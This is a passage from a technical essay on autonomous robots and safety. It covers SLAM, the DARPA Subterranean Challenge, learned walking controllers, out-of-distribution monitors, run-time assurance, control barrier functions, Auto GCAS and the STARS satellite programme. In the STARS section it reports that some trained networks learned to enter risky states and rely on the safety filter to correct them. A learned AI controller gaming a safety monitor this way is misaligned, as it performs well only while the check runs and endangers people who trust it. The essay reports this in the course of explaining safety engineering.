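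The robot builds its map by placing each scan at the position where it estimates the scan was taken. The software then marks which ground the robot can cross and where known, passable ground borders unexplored space. The robot explores by heading for these borders, called frontiers. An error in position distorts the map, and a distorted map causes errors in position, so engineers solve the two problems together using simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM. *Present and Future of SLAM in Extreme Underground Environments* (2022), a survey of six teams in the Subterranean Challenge, found that virtually all of them built their SLAM systems around lidar.

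To correct its drift, the robot needs something to check its position against. Suppose it walks round a loop and returns to a doorway it has already mapped, but now places the doorway three metres from where it first recorded it. The doorway hasn't moved, so the three metres are accumulated error. The software matches the two sightings and spreads the correction back along the loop, a step known as loop closure.

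The correction from loop closure can be large. One of CERBERUS's four-legged robots walked 687 metres during the final, with an average position error of 1.8 metres. When the team later reprocessed the data from all its robots together, including matches between their paths, the error fell to 0.36 metres. But a false match can move a whole section of the map. During the competition, the white corridor led the same software to match the wrong features, which skewed its maps and slowed it down. The operator mostly relied on the positions each robot had calculated for itself.

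Some machines can check themselves against the outside world. An underwater vehicle can come near the surface, pick up a satellite signal and measure how far its position estimate has drifted. In *Challenges and Progress in Behavior-Based Adaptive Autonomy*, Balasuriya, Mayer and Fry propose setting a limit on this error for each mission and changing the plan when the error exceeds it. A robot can also detect an error from a contradiction. Drift raised the ground on one CERBERUS robot's map to the robot's knees, leaving it no valid place to start a route, so the software discarded the terrain map and built a new one.

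When one method of estimating motion stops working, the robot can switch to another. In the white corridor, a lidar scan fits equally well if the software slides it a metre forward, so the scan can't determine how far the robot has moved in that direction. Software can test for this ambiguity before accepting a result, and CERBERUS's robots then switched to other estimates. Team CoSTAR, led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, ran several estimates alongside its main one, using cameras, thermal images, radar and wheel turns, and combined them according to the estimated reliability of each.

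A machine that switches between methods needs rules for deciding when one has become unreliable. Tranzatto and colleagues set these rules by hand and concede that they may not work in other places. The confidence figures also have to be accurate, which is part of the problem of telling when a machine faces conditions it can't handle.

### The Subterranean Challenge

The Subterranean Challenge was the first public test of all these methods together on this scale. DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, ran it for three years at a cost of $82 million. The final was held in September 2021 in a cavern in Louisville, Kentucky, on a course that combined mine tunnels, a mock underground railway and natural caves. Robots have improved in the five years since, but the competition is still unusually useful evidence because DARPA designed the course, kept it secret from the teams and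 surveyed the true position of every object.

Eight teams had an hour each to find 40 objects, including backpacks, mobile phones and heated mannequins representing survivors. A team scored a point when it named an object correctly and gave its position to within five metres. Only one person per team could communicate with the robots. CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61 each found 23 objects, and CERBERUS won the tie because it had scored its last point earlier. The other six teams found 18, 17, 13, seven, two and two.

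CSIRO Data61's team failed to score 17 of the 40 objects. Its robots never reached nine of them and passed three without detecting them. They detected the other five, but the data arrived too late or the location was too vague to score.

Rock blocks radio, so several teams had robots drop relay nodes, small battery-powered radios that pass messages along a chain. CSIRO Data61's node unfolded two side panels to turn itself upright, then raised its antennas and switched on its radio. The robots dropped nodes to one side to avoid blocking the passage. The team had written software to drop nodes automatically when the signal weakened, but did not use it because a badly placed node could make a narrow tunnel impassable. The team also had no regular access to an underground site where it could test the feature properly.

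CERBERUS dropped only three of its eight nodes because, according to Tranzatto and colleagues, the operator was too busy to decide where to put them and the robots could manage without constant contact. The plan allowed for lost links. The operator gave each robot between five and 13 minutes to explore beyond radio range, after which it had to turn back. When it was in range again, it sent its findings and received a new task.

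This worked well until a robot's way back was blocked. DARPA had hidden obstacles on the course that moved after a robot passed, and one blocked the path of a CERBERUS robot that was out of contact. After some time without progress, the software commanded the robot to retrace its steps, but the obstacle was in the way. Only the operator could cancel that command, and doing so required the radio link that the robot had lost. The operator didn't know that the robot was stuck, and it stayed there for the rest of the run. A second robot met the same problem within radio range, and the operator freed it by ordering it to explore elsewhere.

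CSIRO Data61 lost more robots but achieved the same score. Its four ground robots were two heavy tracked machines, Rat and Bear, and two four-legged ones, Bluey and Bingo. Bingo fell in the cave after 22 minutes. At about 28 minutes, Rat threw a track while turning across a mine rail and could not move. Bluey, out of contact, had climbed the stairs to the railway platform, come down the other side and passed close enough to Bingo to collect some of its data by radio. It came back into range after about half an hour and delivered the data, then fell at about 40 minutes. The operator steered Bear, the only ground robot still able to move, towards the fallen robots. Bear dropped relay nodes on the way until it connected with Bluey. Bluey's last detection reached the base with 25 seconds remaining and earned the point that tied the score.

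The robots could do this because their software stored important data and passed it to any machine that came within range. Three of the four ground robots were out of action after two thirds of the hour, yet the team lost very little of what it had found, so its information degraded gracefully. But the last stage relied heavily on the operator. Bear spent about 71% of the run either driving to points the operator had set or under direct joystick control. These robots also carried only sensors. If each had carried a casualty, three people would have been stranded underground, however well the team recovered the data.

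According to Kottege and colleagues' summary of DARPA's own analysis, the most successful teams used different kinds of robots built on reliable commercial machines, and this mixture reduced the impact of losing some of them. Angela Maio, who led DARPA's virtual competition, told Communications of the ACM that the obstacles required drones, legged robots and wheeled robots to work together.

The scores of the two best teams only partly support this. CERBERUS's four legged robots found all 23 of its objects. The team's only drone to take off flew up into the roof of the starting area instead of into the cave, and a safety pilot landed it. CSIRO Data61's drones also found nothing in the final. They could not reach good places to take off, and the team launched one only so that Bear, the robot carrying it, could fit through a low passage. Mixing types of ground robot was more useful. CSIRO Data61's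 legged robots climbed stairs and covered ground quickly, and a tracked robot survived to recover their data. CERBERUS parked a wheeled rover near the entrance as a radio hub.

A spare of the same kind is less useful because it can fail in the same way, as happened in the preliminary rounds. On the first day, Bluey fell on the railway tracks within ten minutes. On the second day, the team sent Bingo, the same model, into the same part of the course, and it slipped on the tracks after about eight minutes. In the final, the team avoided a third fall because the operator had learned from the first two, gave that area a low priority and kept Bluey away from it.

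DARPA later moved to larger vehicles in its work on rough ground. Its RACER programme, which began in 2021, developed driving software that engineers can install on any ground vehicle with suitable sensors. *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint* (Daigle, 2026) reports that in final tests in the last quarter of 2025, the vehicles crossed complex terrain without human intervention, satellite positioning or routes mapped beforehand. The article, a trade magazine's summary of DARPA's own announcement, reports "mission-relevant speeds" but gives no figures for speed, distance or failure rate, so nobody can compare the result with the scores from Kentucky.

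### Learning to walk on unknown ground

Most of the robots that dropped out in Kentucky had lost their footing, and a robot cannot learn from a map how slippery a rail is. Engineers cannot write a rule for every surface, so since about 2020 many have trained walking controllers in simulation, where a robot can fall millions of times without damage. They vary the friction, slope and load so that the controller has to cope with a range of conditions.

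A controller that has to suit every surface tends to be overcautious, and would do better if it knew which surface it was on. Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA) estimates this from the robot's own movements. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) tested the method on a 12-kilogram four-legged robot without cameras.

Training has two stages. In the first, the simulator supplies a list, e, of 17 numbers that describe conditions a real robot could not measure directly. They cover the mass and position of the load, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the height of the ground. A neural network, μ, compresses the list into eight numbers:

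z = μ(e)

A second network, π, then chooses the next position for each of the 12 joints:

aₜ = π(xₜ, aₜ₋₁, zₜ)

Here xₜ is the robot's current state, including its joint angles, its tilt and which feet touch the ground, and aₜ₋₁ is the previous command. The two networks learn together by trial and error in simulation, where the robot gains points for moving forward and loses them for jerky or wasteful movement.

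On a real robot, nobody can supply e. But hidden conditions leave traces in how the robot moves. If a knee straightens less than the command would normally achieve, the robot is probably carrying a load. If a foot travels further than expected, it may be slipping. In the second stage, a third network, φ, learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half-second of states and commands:

ẑₜ = φ(xₜ₋₅₀, …, xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₅₀, …, aₜ₋₁)

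The simulator knows the true z, so training reduces the difference between z and the estimate ẑ. Kumar and colleagues collected the training data while the simulated robot walked using φ's own estimates, which were poor at first. If they had used the true values, φ would have been trained only on smooth walking, with no examples of recovering from a stumble.

On the real robot, φ updates its estimate ten times a second and π sends commands a hundred times a second. The networks stay fixed after training, and only the eight numbers change.

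In simulated tests, RMA succeeded in 73.5% of trials. The same controller succeeded in 52.1% without the adaptation network, but that comparison overstates the benefit of adapting, because the controller was built to use the eight numbers the network estimates. A controller trained from the start without those numbers succeeded in 62.4%, so the gain from adapting is closer to 11 percentage points. A controller given the true values succeeded in 76.2%, which suggests that better estimates could have added little more.

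With plastic wrapped round its feet, the real robot crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs. It walked down stairs on a hiking trail in 70% of trials, although it had not trained on stairs. The indoor results come from five trials of each task, so one more fall would lower a success rate by 20 points. Kumar and colleagues also say that a robot without vision has limits, and that theirs sometimes failed after a sudden drop on the stairs.

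A robot that sees a step can lift its foot in time, but its vision can be wrong. Tall grass looks solid to a depth sensor, and snow can leave a hole in the map. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained a controller to use vision when it is reliable and touch when it isn't. They ran it on ANYmal, the four-legged robot that CERBERUS also used.

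They first trained a "teacher" controller in simulation with perfect information about the terrain. They then trained a "student" to copy the teacher's actions using only the inputs a real robot would have: joint sensor readings and a height map, which the simulator corrupted with noise, false heights and gaps. The student uses a network with memory to combine these inputs into a running estimate of the ground. Because the map was often wrong in training, the network learned to give it less weight when it conflicted with the joint readings.

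In one test, a robot's sensors registered a block of foam as a solid step, so the robot prepared to stand on it. When the foam gave way under its foot, the controller revised its estimate of the ground.

Miki and colleagues compared the controller with an earlier one that used touch alone, running ten trials at each step height. The earlier controller began to fail often at 20 centimetres, while the new one reliably climbed steps up to 30.5 centimetres. The new controller also walked at 1.2 metres per second on flat ground, twice as fast as the earlier one. On a 2.2-kilometre mountain trail in Switzerland, the robot finished in 78 minutes, close to the 76 minutes listed in a hiking guide. It did not fall, and it stopped only so the team could refit a detached shoe and change its batteries.

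As in the dust calculation above, feeling with the legs serves here as the sensor with different weaknesses. But touch and vision can still fail from the same cause. Snow on a staircase blinds the depth sensors and makes the feet slip. The slipping then corrupts the robot's estimate of its own movement, which the map depends on. The controller coped with snowy stairs in the team's trials because its training had included maps that were wrong in several ways at once.

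Miki and colleagues report no falls in any of their field trials, though they chose the sites themselves. The Subterranean Challenge was a harder test. ANYmal mostly walked well there, but in the first preliminary run one robot caught a foot in a railway track, kept trying to move forward and shut down when its motors drew too much current.

Drones have a similar problem with wind. Neural-Fly, which engineers at the California Institute of Technology published in 2022, changes even less of the controller in flight than RMA does. It treats the force of the air on the drone as a weighted sum:

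F ≈ c₁h₁(x) + c₂h₂(x) + … + cₙhₙ(x)

The functions h₁ to hₙ describe how the force depends on the drone's motion, x, in any wind. A neural network learns them before the flight from about 12 minutes of flight data, and they stay fixed during the flight. The coefficients c₁ to cₙ describe the current wind. In flight, the controller compares the force it predicted with the force implied by the drone's movement, and adjusts the coefficients to reduce the difference. Because it adjusts only a few numbers, it can respond to a gust quickly, and engineers can use established adaptive control theory to bound the error.

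Recent work has made walking robots much more agile. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) describes a single controller that takes a robot over stairs, hurdles, stepping stones, gaps and fallen branches, switching between skills by itself and using only the sensors and computer on board. The robot briefly reached six metres per second, five times the walking speed of Miki's robot, but only while dropping from a height. Other research, including *Learning Perceptive Platform Adaptive Locomotion Controllers for Quadrupedal Robots* (2026), aims for controllers that adapt to different robot bodies as well as different ground. That could matter in the field, because damage such as a bent leg changes the body the controller has to move.

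### What a machine cannot adapt to

A system can adapt only to the kinds of change that its designers or its training represented in some form. A robot using RMA handled new conditions by extending what it had learned about loads and heights. It carried 12 kilograms, its own weight, after training with no more than six, and it walked down stairs, which it had never encountered. Its training had already varied the load, and the simulator's uneven terrain had included drops in the ground.

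A dead motor would fall outside the controller's training, which varied each motor's strength only between 90% and 110% of normal and so didn't teach the robot to walk on three legs. The controller would still produce eight numbers and act on them, even if they were meaningless.

When a track on one of CSIRO Data61's robots lost its grip, the software kept spinning it to get free. Motors overheated and burned out several times because the software didn't account for heat. It could adapt to this risk only after engineers had seen the failures and added a model that estimated the temperature inside the motor from its current and the temperature of its casing. With this model and stronger motors, the robots could safely use short bursts of high power.

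Adaptation also makes a machine harder to verify. A controller with fixed settings should respond the same way to the same inputs, but an adaptive one may respond differently on the same patch of ice, depending on what it crossed in the previous half-second. Testers therefore have to consider sequences of conditions as well as individual conditions. Even RMA's eight numbers are too many to check exhaustively, because trying every combination of ten values for each would take 100 million tests on a single piece of ground.

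RMA and Neural-Fly limit this problem because their networks stay fixed and only a short list of numbers changes. Engineers can inspect those numbers during a run and set limits on them. A robot that retrained its whole network in the field could in principle adapt to far more, but it would then be crossing a minefield with a different controller from the one that passed its tests. Someone would have to decide how much of the testing to repeat.

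## How can a machine tell that it is out of its depth, and what should it do then?

No part of the RMA controller checks whether its eight numbers still make sense. Engineers can add a separate monitor to do this, but it is useful only if it catches most of the dangerous cases without constant false alarms, and if the machine has a better option than carrying on.

### Why a network's own confidence is a poor warning

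Many networks already produce a figure that looks like confidence. Take a vision system that sorts the ground ahead into track, ditch or person. It gives each class a raw score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the score for class i, pᵢ is its share, and the sum runs over all the classes. Scores of 6, 2 and 1 give "track" a share of 97.6%. The formula has no option for "none of these", so even for a picture of smoke, the network divides all the shares among track, ditch and person.

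Strange inputs can also produce large scores. Doubling all three scores raises the share of "track" to 99.96%, although it adds no information about the scene. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proves that in a very common type of network, scaling up almost any input far enough produces very high confidence.

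Engineers can rescale the confidence percentages so that answers marked 90% are right nine times in ten. They do this with familiar kinds of pictures, so the correction may not hold in smoke. The Department of Defense guidebook similarly warns that the performance of "black box" components in untested scenarios is unknown.

### What the detectors measure

The most direct check measures how far a new input lies from the training data. Comparing pixels works badly, because two pictures of the same track can differ in every pixel. Engineers compare features instead, the list of numbers in which the network summarises a picture. If one feature averaged 10 in training with a standard deviation of 2, a picture that scores 18 is four standard deviations out. The Mahalanobis distance, D, does this for many features at once:

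D² = (z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m)

Here z is the new picture's features, m is their average in training, and S is a matrix that records how much each feature varies and which ones rise and fall together. S⁻¹ is the inverse of S, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. A large D means that the input is unusual, but the network may still answer correctly, as it might for a freshly painted ambulance. The method also assumes that the features preserve the differences that matter. If the network learned to ignore haze, clear and hazy pictures may have nearly the same features.

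Another approach is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points. Training pushes them towards the same answers on familiar pictures but leaves more room to differ on unfamiliar ones, so wide disagreement suggests that their answers are unreliable. That disagreement isn't guaranteed, because networks with the same training data and design can make the same mistake, as the two Patriot batteries did with the F/A-18. Running five networks also takes about five times as much computing as running one, which drains a small robot's battery faster.

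A robot can check its sensors against one another without any training data. Suppose its wheel counts show that it has moved ten metres and its lidar shows six, when the two normally agree to within half a metre. The disagreement reveals a fault, probably slipping wheels, but two sensors can't show which is wrong. A third can, if it doesn't share a weakness with either. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial on safety monitors, also recommend simpler checks. Software can look for a missing "heartbeat", the regular signal that shows a component is running, or for a reading outside any reasonable range.

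A monitor can also track progress on the task. If a robot has used 60% of its battery and covered 40% of its route, something is wrong, whatever the cause. This method works without a list of possible failures, but the warning comes late because the robot must fall behind before the monitor can detect it. Such a warning would not have helped during Ingenuity's last landing. The blocked CERBERUS robot in Kentucky did detect its lack of progress, but its fallback failed.

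All these methods produce a score, and someone has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. Conformal prediction sets this threshold with a guarantee. Engineers record the monitor's highest score in each of n normal runs, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and use the k-th as the threshold:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

ε is the false-alarm rate they will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 runs and ε at 5%, k is 190. A new normal run is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, so it has at most a 10 in 200, or 5%, chance of scoring above the 190th. The argument works for any network and any scoring method.

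The false-alarm guarantee assumes that the new run comes from the same conditions as the old ones, and smoke breaks that assumption. The guarantee therefore limits false alarms in normal conditions but does not limit how many dangerous cases the monitor misses. Engineers can calibrate on recorded failures to limit missed alarms, but only for failures of the same kind. The guarantee also applies only to the average across normal runs. If one normal run in ten takes place at dusk, the monitor could raise a false alarm on half the dusk runs and none of the others and still meet its 5% target.

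### Language models as slower monitors

Some dangers are familiar things arranged in an unusual way. A wire and a farm track are both ordinary, but a wire stretched across the track at ankle height may set off a mine. A detector that measures only how unusual each object looks could miss the tripwire.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) uses two stages to catch such cases. The first turns a description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with embeddings from normal operation. This is fast enough to run continuously. If the scene is unusual, a slower language model determines whether the difference matters and which fallback to use. Meanwhile, the planner keeps the machine on a path from which it can still carry out any fallback. The team tested the method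 in simulation and on a small drone.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) combines two methods for detecting failures in robots that handle objects. A fast check compares a robot's successive plans to catch erratic behaviour. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, identifies when a robot is moving smoothly but makes no progress on its task. Together they detected 18% more failures than either did alone.

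The slow monitor is a learned component, so it can be out of its depth too. It also needs a powerful computer on board or a link to one elsewhere, and the robot behind the ridge has lost its link.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 in 200 of a robot's decisions falls outside its operating envelope, and a monitor catches 95% of these but also raises false alarms on 2% of the decisions inside the envelope. In 10,000 decisions, 50 fall outside the envelope and the monitor catches 47 or 48. The other 9,950 produce 199 false alarms, so about four alarms in five are false. A robot that makes ten decisions a second would get a false alarm roughly every five seconds.

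Even if the monitor caught all 50 real cases, 80% of its alarms would still be false. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would leave only about ten false alarms, and five in six alarms would be correct. Requiring a second, equally good monitor to agree would leave about four false alarms and still catch 45 of the 50 real cases. This works only if the two monitors make independent errors, which they probably don't if both check the same camera picture.

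The proportion of alarms that are correct also depends on where the robot is. In dense smoke, where half of its decisions might fall outside the envelope, 98% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. Designers can match the robot's response to the setting. On a clear day, one alarm might only slow the robot, while several in a row would trigger a fallback.

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on their consequences. Hobbs and colleagues compare a lift with a fighter aircraft. A lift should almost never fail to detect a person between its closing doors, and a false alarm matters little because passengers can usually take the stairs. An unnecessary manoeuvre in a fighter can interrupt the mission, and pilots who lose confidence in the system may switch it off.

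### Run-time assurance, step by step

Run-time assurance builds the response to danger into the machine. The complex controller can be a neural network or even a human pilot. In one common version, the system repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates where the machine would be one step later if it obeyed.
3. From that point, the monitor simulates the backup controller taking over, for example by braking.
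4. If the simulated path breaks no limit and ends somewhere the machine can safely remain, the switching rule lets the command through.
5. Otherwise, the switching rule sends the backup controller's command instead.

The monitor lets a command through only if the backup would still work afterwards, so the machine still has a safe way out at the next step, provided that the simulation was accurate. Checking only the current position would not be enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer avoid doing so.

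The monitor does not depend on how the complex controller works, so engineers can retrain a neural network without re-verifying the safety mechanism. Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers still need some confidence in that controller.

Designers also have to decide when the complex controller gets control back. An "unlatched" system returns it as soon as the danger has passed, which can make the machine switch rapidly between controllers. A "latched" system keeps the backup in control until it meets a separate condition, such as a clear path ahead. Rapid switching could cause repeated hard braking, which a casualty on a stretcher would feel.

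### Control barriers and a braking example

A control barrier function lets the safety mechanism intervene gradually. Engineers describe the machine's motion by

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

where x is the machine's state, such as its position and speed, ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, and u is the command. The function f gives the change that would happen without a command, and g gives the effect of the command. The engineers then define a safety margin, h(x), which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. A command is acceptable if

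∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)u] + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The gradient ∇h(x) shows how the margin changes with each part of the state, so the first term is the margin's rate of change under the command. The engineers choose the function α, which is zero when the margin is zero and rises with it. The condition lets the margin shrink quickly when it is large, more slowly when it is small, and not at all when it reaches zero. The filter sends the command closest to the complex controller's output among those that meet the condition.

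Consider a robot at distance d from a wall, moving towards it at speed v. It can accelerate or brake at up to b = 1 metre per second squared. It needs a distance of v²/2b to stop, so a suitable margin is

h = 2bd − v²

The distance falls at the rate v, and the speed changes at the rate u, the commanded acceleration. If α(h) = kh, with k set to 1 per second, the condition becomes

−2v(b + u) + kh ≥ 0

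For a moving robot, this means u can be at most kh/2v − b. The table shows the result at 2 metres per second.

| Distance to wall | Margin h | Highest acceleration the condition allows | Effect on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 16 | 3 m/s², more than the robot can produce | None |
| 4 m | 4 | 0 | It may hold its speed but not accelerate |
| 3 m | 2 | −0.5 m/s² | It must brake at half strength or more |
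| 2 m | 0 | −1 m/s² | It must brake at full strength |

A simple switch would do nothing until two metres, then brake as hard as possible. A larger k makes the filter act later and more sharply.

The proof that the robot will stop assumes a certain braking force. On wet grass, the brakes might deliver only half that force. If the robot begins full braking two metres from the wall, it hits the wall at 1.4 metres per second, even though the monitor and the backup both worked as designed. Engineers can require the condition to hold for a range of braking forces, but someone still has to choose the range. If the range includes half the assumed force, the robot has to allow four metres to stop, even on dry ground where it needs two.

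### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best operational evidence for run-time assurance comes from fighter aircraft, where the complex controller is a human pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), the Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed it together. Crashes of this kind account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of pilot deaths in the F-16.

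In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that the instructor, in another aircraft, called three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a meeting between test crews and an allied trainee who had survived such a blackout.

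The designers gave first priority to doing no harm, second to not interfering with the pilot, and third to preventing collisions. Air Combat Command describes the second as activating only when a ground collision would otherwise follow. Pilots can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. It does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Without that last restriction, a faulty navigation unit could make the aircraft roll upside down and pull into the ground.

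To decide how late an automatic system should take over and pull an aircraft out of a dive, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they felt they had to. The study led to a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the system could still clear the ground. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so a later recovery is not a nuisance. One pilot told the developers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off.

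Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the test team flew 141 hours and made about 1,600 automatic recoveries before fielding. Installation on F-16s began in September 2014, and the system saved two pilots within four months. The latest published counts are undated and differ slightly. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 saves and 13 pilots. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that work to expand and upgrade the F-16 system continues.

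These saves are persuasive because an unconscious pilot could not have recovered the aircraft. But neither count includes crashes that happened despite the system, so the counts can't show how often it fails or confirm the laboratory's claim that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes. The exemptions also leave gaps. Auto GCAS stays inactive during landings, so it might not have saved an F-16 pilot who, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, died in December 2014 after losing his bearings on a landing approach.

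### Learned controllers in the air and in the laboratory

A human pilot usually avoids the ground without help, so Auto GCAS seldom has to act. A monitor might have to step in much more often if a neural network were flying. DARPA and the US Air Force have let learned controllers fly the X-62A, a modified F-16. In April 2024, DARPA reported on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, including the first mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the tests.

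Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take control but did not have to during the dogfights. The flights are good evidence that learned controllers can fly close to another aircraft under supervision, but weaker evidence for machines that work alone, because the pilots were there as a final safeguard.

STARS, an Air Force Research Laboratory programme, tried to automate that line of defence for satellites. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes neural networks that learned by trial and error to steer one satellite around another and inspect it. A filter based on control barriers checked every command. The team reports 14 safety constraints. For example, the satellite must not collide, point sensitive instruments at the Sun or let its battery run down, and if its thrusters fail, its natural drift must not carry it into the other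 satellite.

The filter could satisfy many constraints at once while changing the network's command as little as possible. But when training did not penalise networks for triggering the filter, some learned to enter risky situations and rely on it to correct their commands. Such a network may perform perfectly in tests with the filter running but be dangerous if the filter fails.

The STARS team tested the system in simulation and on indoor drones that imitated the motion of satellites. On processors of the kind used in spacecraft, most versions of the filter ran in under two milliseconds. The team did not test the system in orbit and left studies with operators for later. Operators will be able to change the limits, rank them or switch them off, so they will have to remember which protections are active, as the Patriot crews had to.

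The team and Stanford researchers also verified a network directly, proving that a simple docking network would always bring the vehicle to its target from anywhere within a set region and would never let it hit the target too fast. The proof covered only two-dimensional movement, and such methods can't yet handle large networks or complicated motion.

### What to do when stopping is dangerous

Satellites already have a simple fallback called safe mode. After a fault, the satellite charges its batteries from its solar panels and tries to contact the ground. Aircraft that cannot stop in mid-air can circle in a safe area, and a satellite can enter an orbit around its target that needs no fuel and never brings the two into contact. The machine can keep doing any of these without coming to harm.

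A robot under fire in an open field may have no safe option. Whatever it does, it or its patient could be hit, so designers have to compare the risks of its options instead of proving that one is safe.

| Fallback | What it needs | When it suits | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Working brakes | Cover is close and the patient is stable | The robot becomes a stationary target and the patient loses time |
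| Return | A position estimate, a clear path and enough battery | The robot has just set off, or the danger is ahead | Something blocks the way back, or the patient ends up further from care |
| Continue slowly | At least one sensor that still works | The destination is near or the patient is deteriorating | The trip takes longer, and the robot may miss an obstacle |
| Ask | A working link and an operator who understands the situation | There is time to wait for an answer | Nobody replies, or the radio signal reveals the robot's position |

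An example with invented figures shows how the choice between waiting and driving on changes with cover. Suppose the robot loses its link ten minutes' drive from the ambulance, and the link will take 30 minutes to come back. In the open, the patient has a 1% chance per minute of being killed in an attack, whether or not the robot is moving. Under trees, the chance is 0.1% per minute. Driving on slowly without the operator takes 20 minutes and adds a 5% chance of a fatal accident.

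If the robot stops in the open, waits and then drives on, the chance of losing the patient is about 33%. Continuing slowly reduces it to about 22%. If the robot is already under trees when it loses the link, waiting there is better, with a risk of about 12%. But if the patient is also bleeding, with a further 1% chance of dying in each minute before reaching the ambulance, waiting under the trees carries a risk of about 41%. Continuing slowly is then the better fallback, at 36%, although the robot, the route and the enemy are the same.

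A robot can also use the four options in sequence. It could ask for help while creeping towards the nearest cover, stop there, and drive on if no answer came within a set time. Without a time limit, it could wait indefinitely, which is in effect the same as stopping. The limit also has to give the operator enough time to understand a sudden request.

### Hazards that nobody specified or the machine cannot sense

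Run-time assurance enforces only the limits that engineers have written down. A monitor that checked only speed and obstacles ahead might have let the towed drone boat in Channel Islands Harbor accelerate. The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues describes an interlock monitor, which can block sudden manoeuvres while a robot is attached to something else. Such a monitor could have prevented the accident, but only if someone had identified towing as a hazard and given the boat a way to detect the tow.

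A machine can follow its safety rules and still fail if it does not detect the danger. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain, so it cannot avoid a new mast that is not on the map. An evacuation robot with a rule against driving into craters can still drive into one filled with water if its sensors mistake it for flat ground. A robot that does not measure the patient's pulse or blood loss can obey every limit on speed and slope while the patient dies. Adding a pulse sensor would help only if designers also decided how the robot should weigh a weakening pulse against the danger of driving on.

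Auto GCAS's rule of turning itself off after a subsystem failure does not transfer easily either. The rule makes sense in a fighter because the pilot can usually still fly. On a robot with no driver and no communications link, it would leave the complex controller running without a monitor, just when the controller's sensors might be failing too. Such a robot needs a separate fallback for when the monitor fails, one that doesn't rely on the failed sensor.

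## Who should be in control, and when should control change hands?

A robot that stops and signals for help needs an operator who can help, but the operator may have been watching three other robots or may not have driven this one by hand for months. Designers therefore have to decide beforehand which parts of the job a person keeps and what triggers a transfer of control between person and machine.

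### Four functions instead of one level

People and machines can share control of an evacuation robot. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, on a scale from 1 to 10. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 2 the computer offers a full set of options. At level 5 the computer carries out its own suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it in time. At level 10 it acts without regard to the human. Patriot crews in effect moved from level 5 to level 6 when they switched from semi-automatic to automatic mode.

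The table applies the scheme to a robot carrying a soldier to an ambulance.

| Function | Example on the robot | With a good link | After the link drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Pointing the cameras, reading the patient's pulse | Robot, though the operator can turn a camera | Robot |
| Analysing it | Marking ground the robot can cross | Robot, with the operator checking doubtful patches | Robot |
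| Choosing an action | Picking a route or turning back | Robot offers three routes and the operator picks one | Robot, within limits set before the trip |
| Carrying it out | Steering and braking | Robot, though the operator can take the joystick | Robot |

The robot does most of the sensing and steering throughout, but it must start choosing routes alone when the link drops. This means that the function it most needs to perform correctly without help is the one it performs least in normal operation.

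Parasuraman and colleagues advise designers to judge each level of automation first by how it affects the person, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then by its reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. They put the person first because automation changes what people do as well as relieving them of work. If the robot marks the ground it can cross, the operator may stop studying the ground and miss a wrong mark. The scale is only a rough guide, though. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. The scale also includes no rule for when to change levels.

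### Who may change the arrangement

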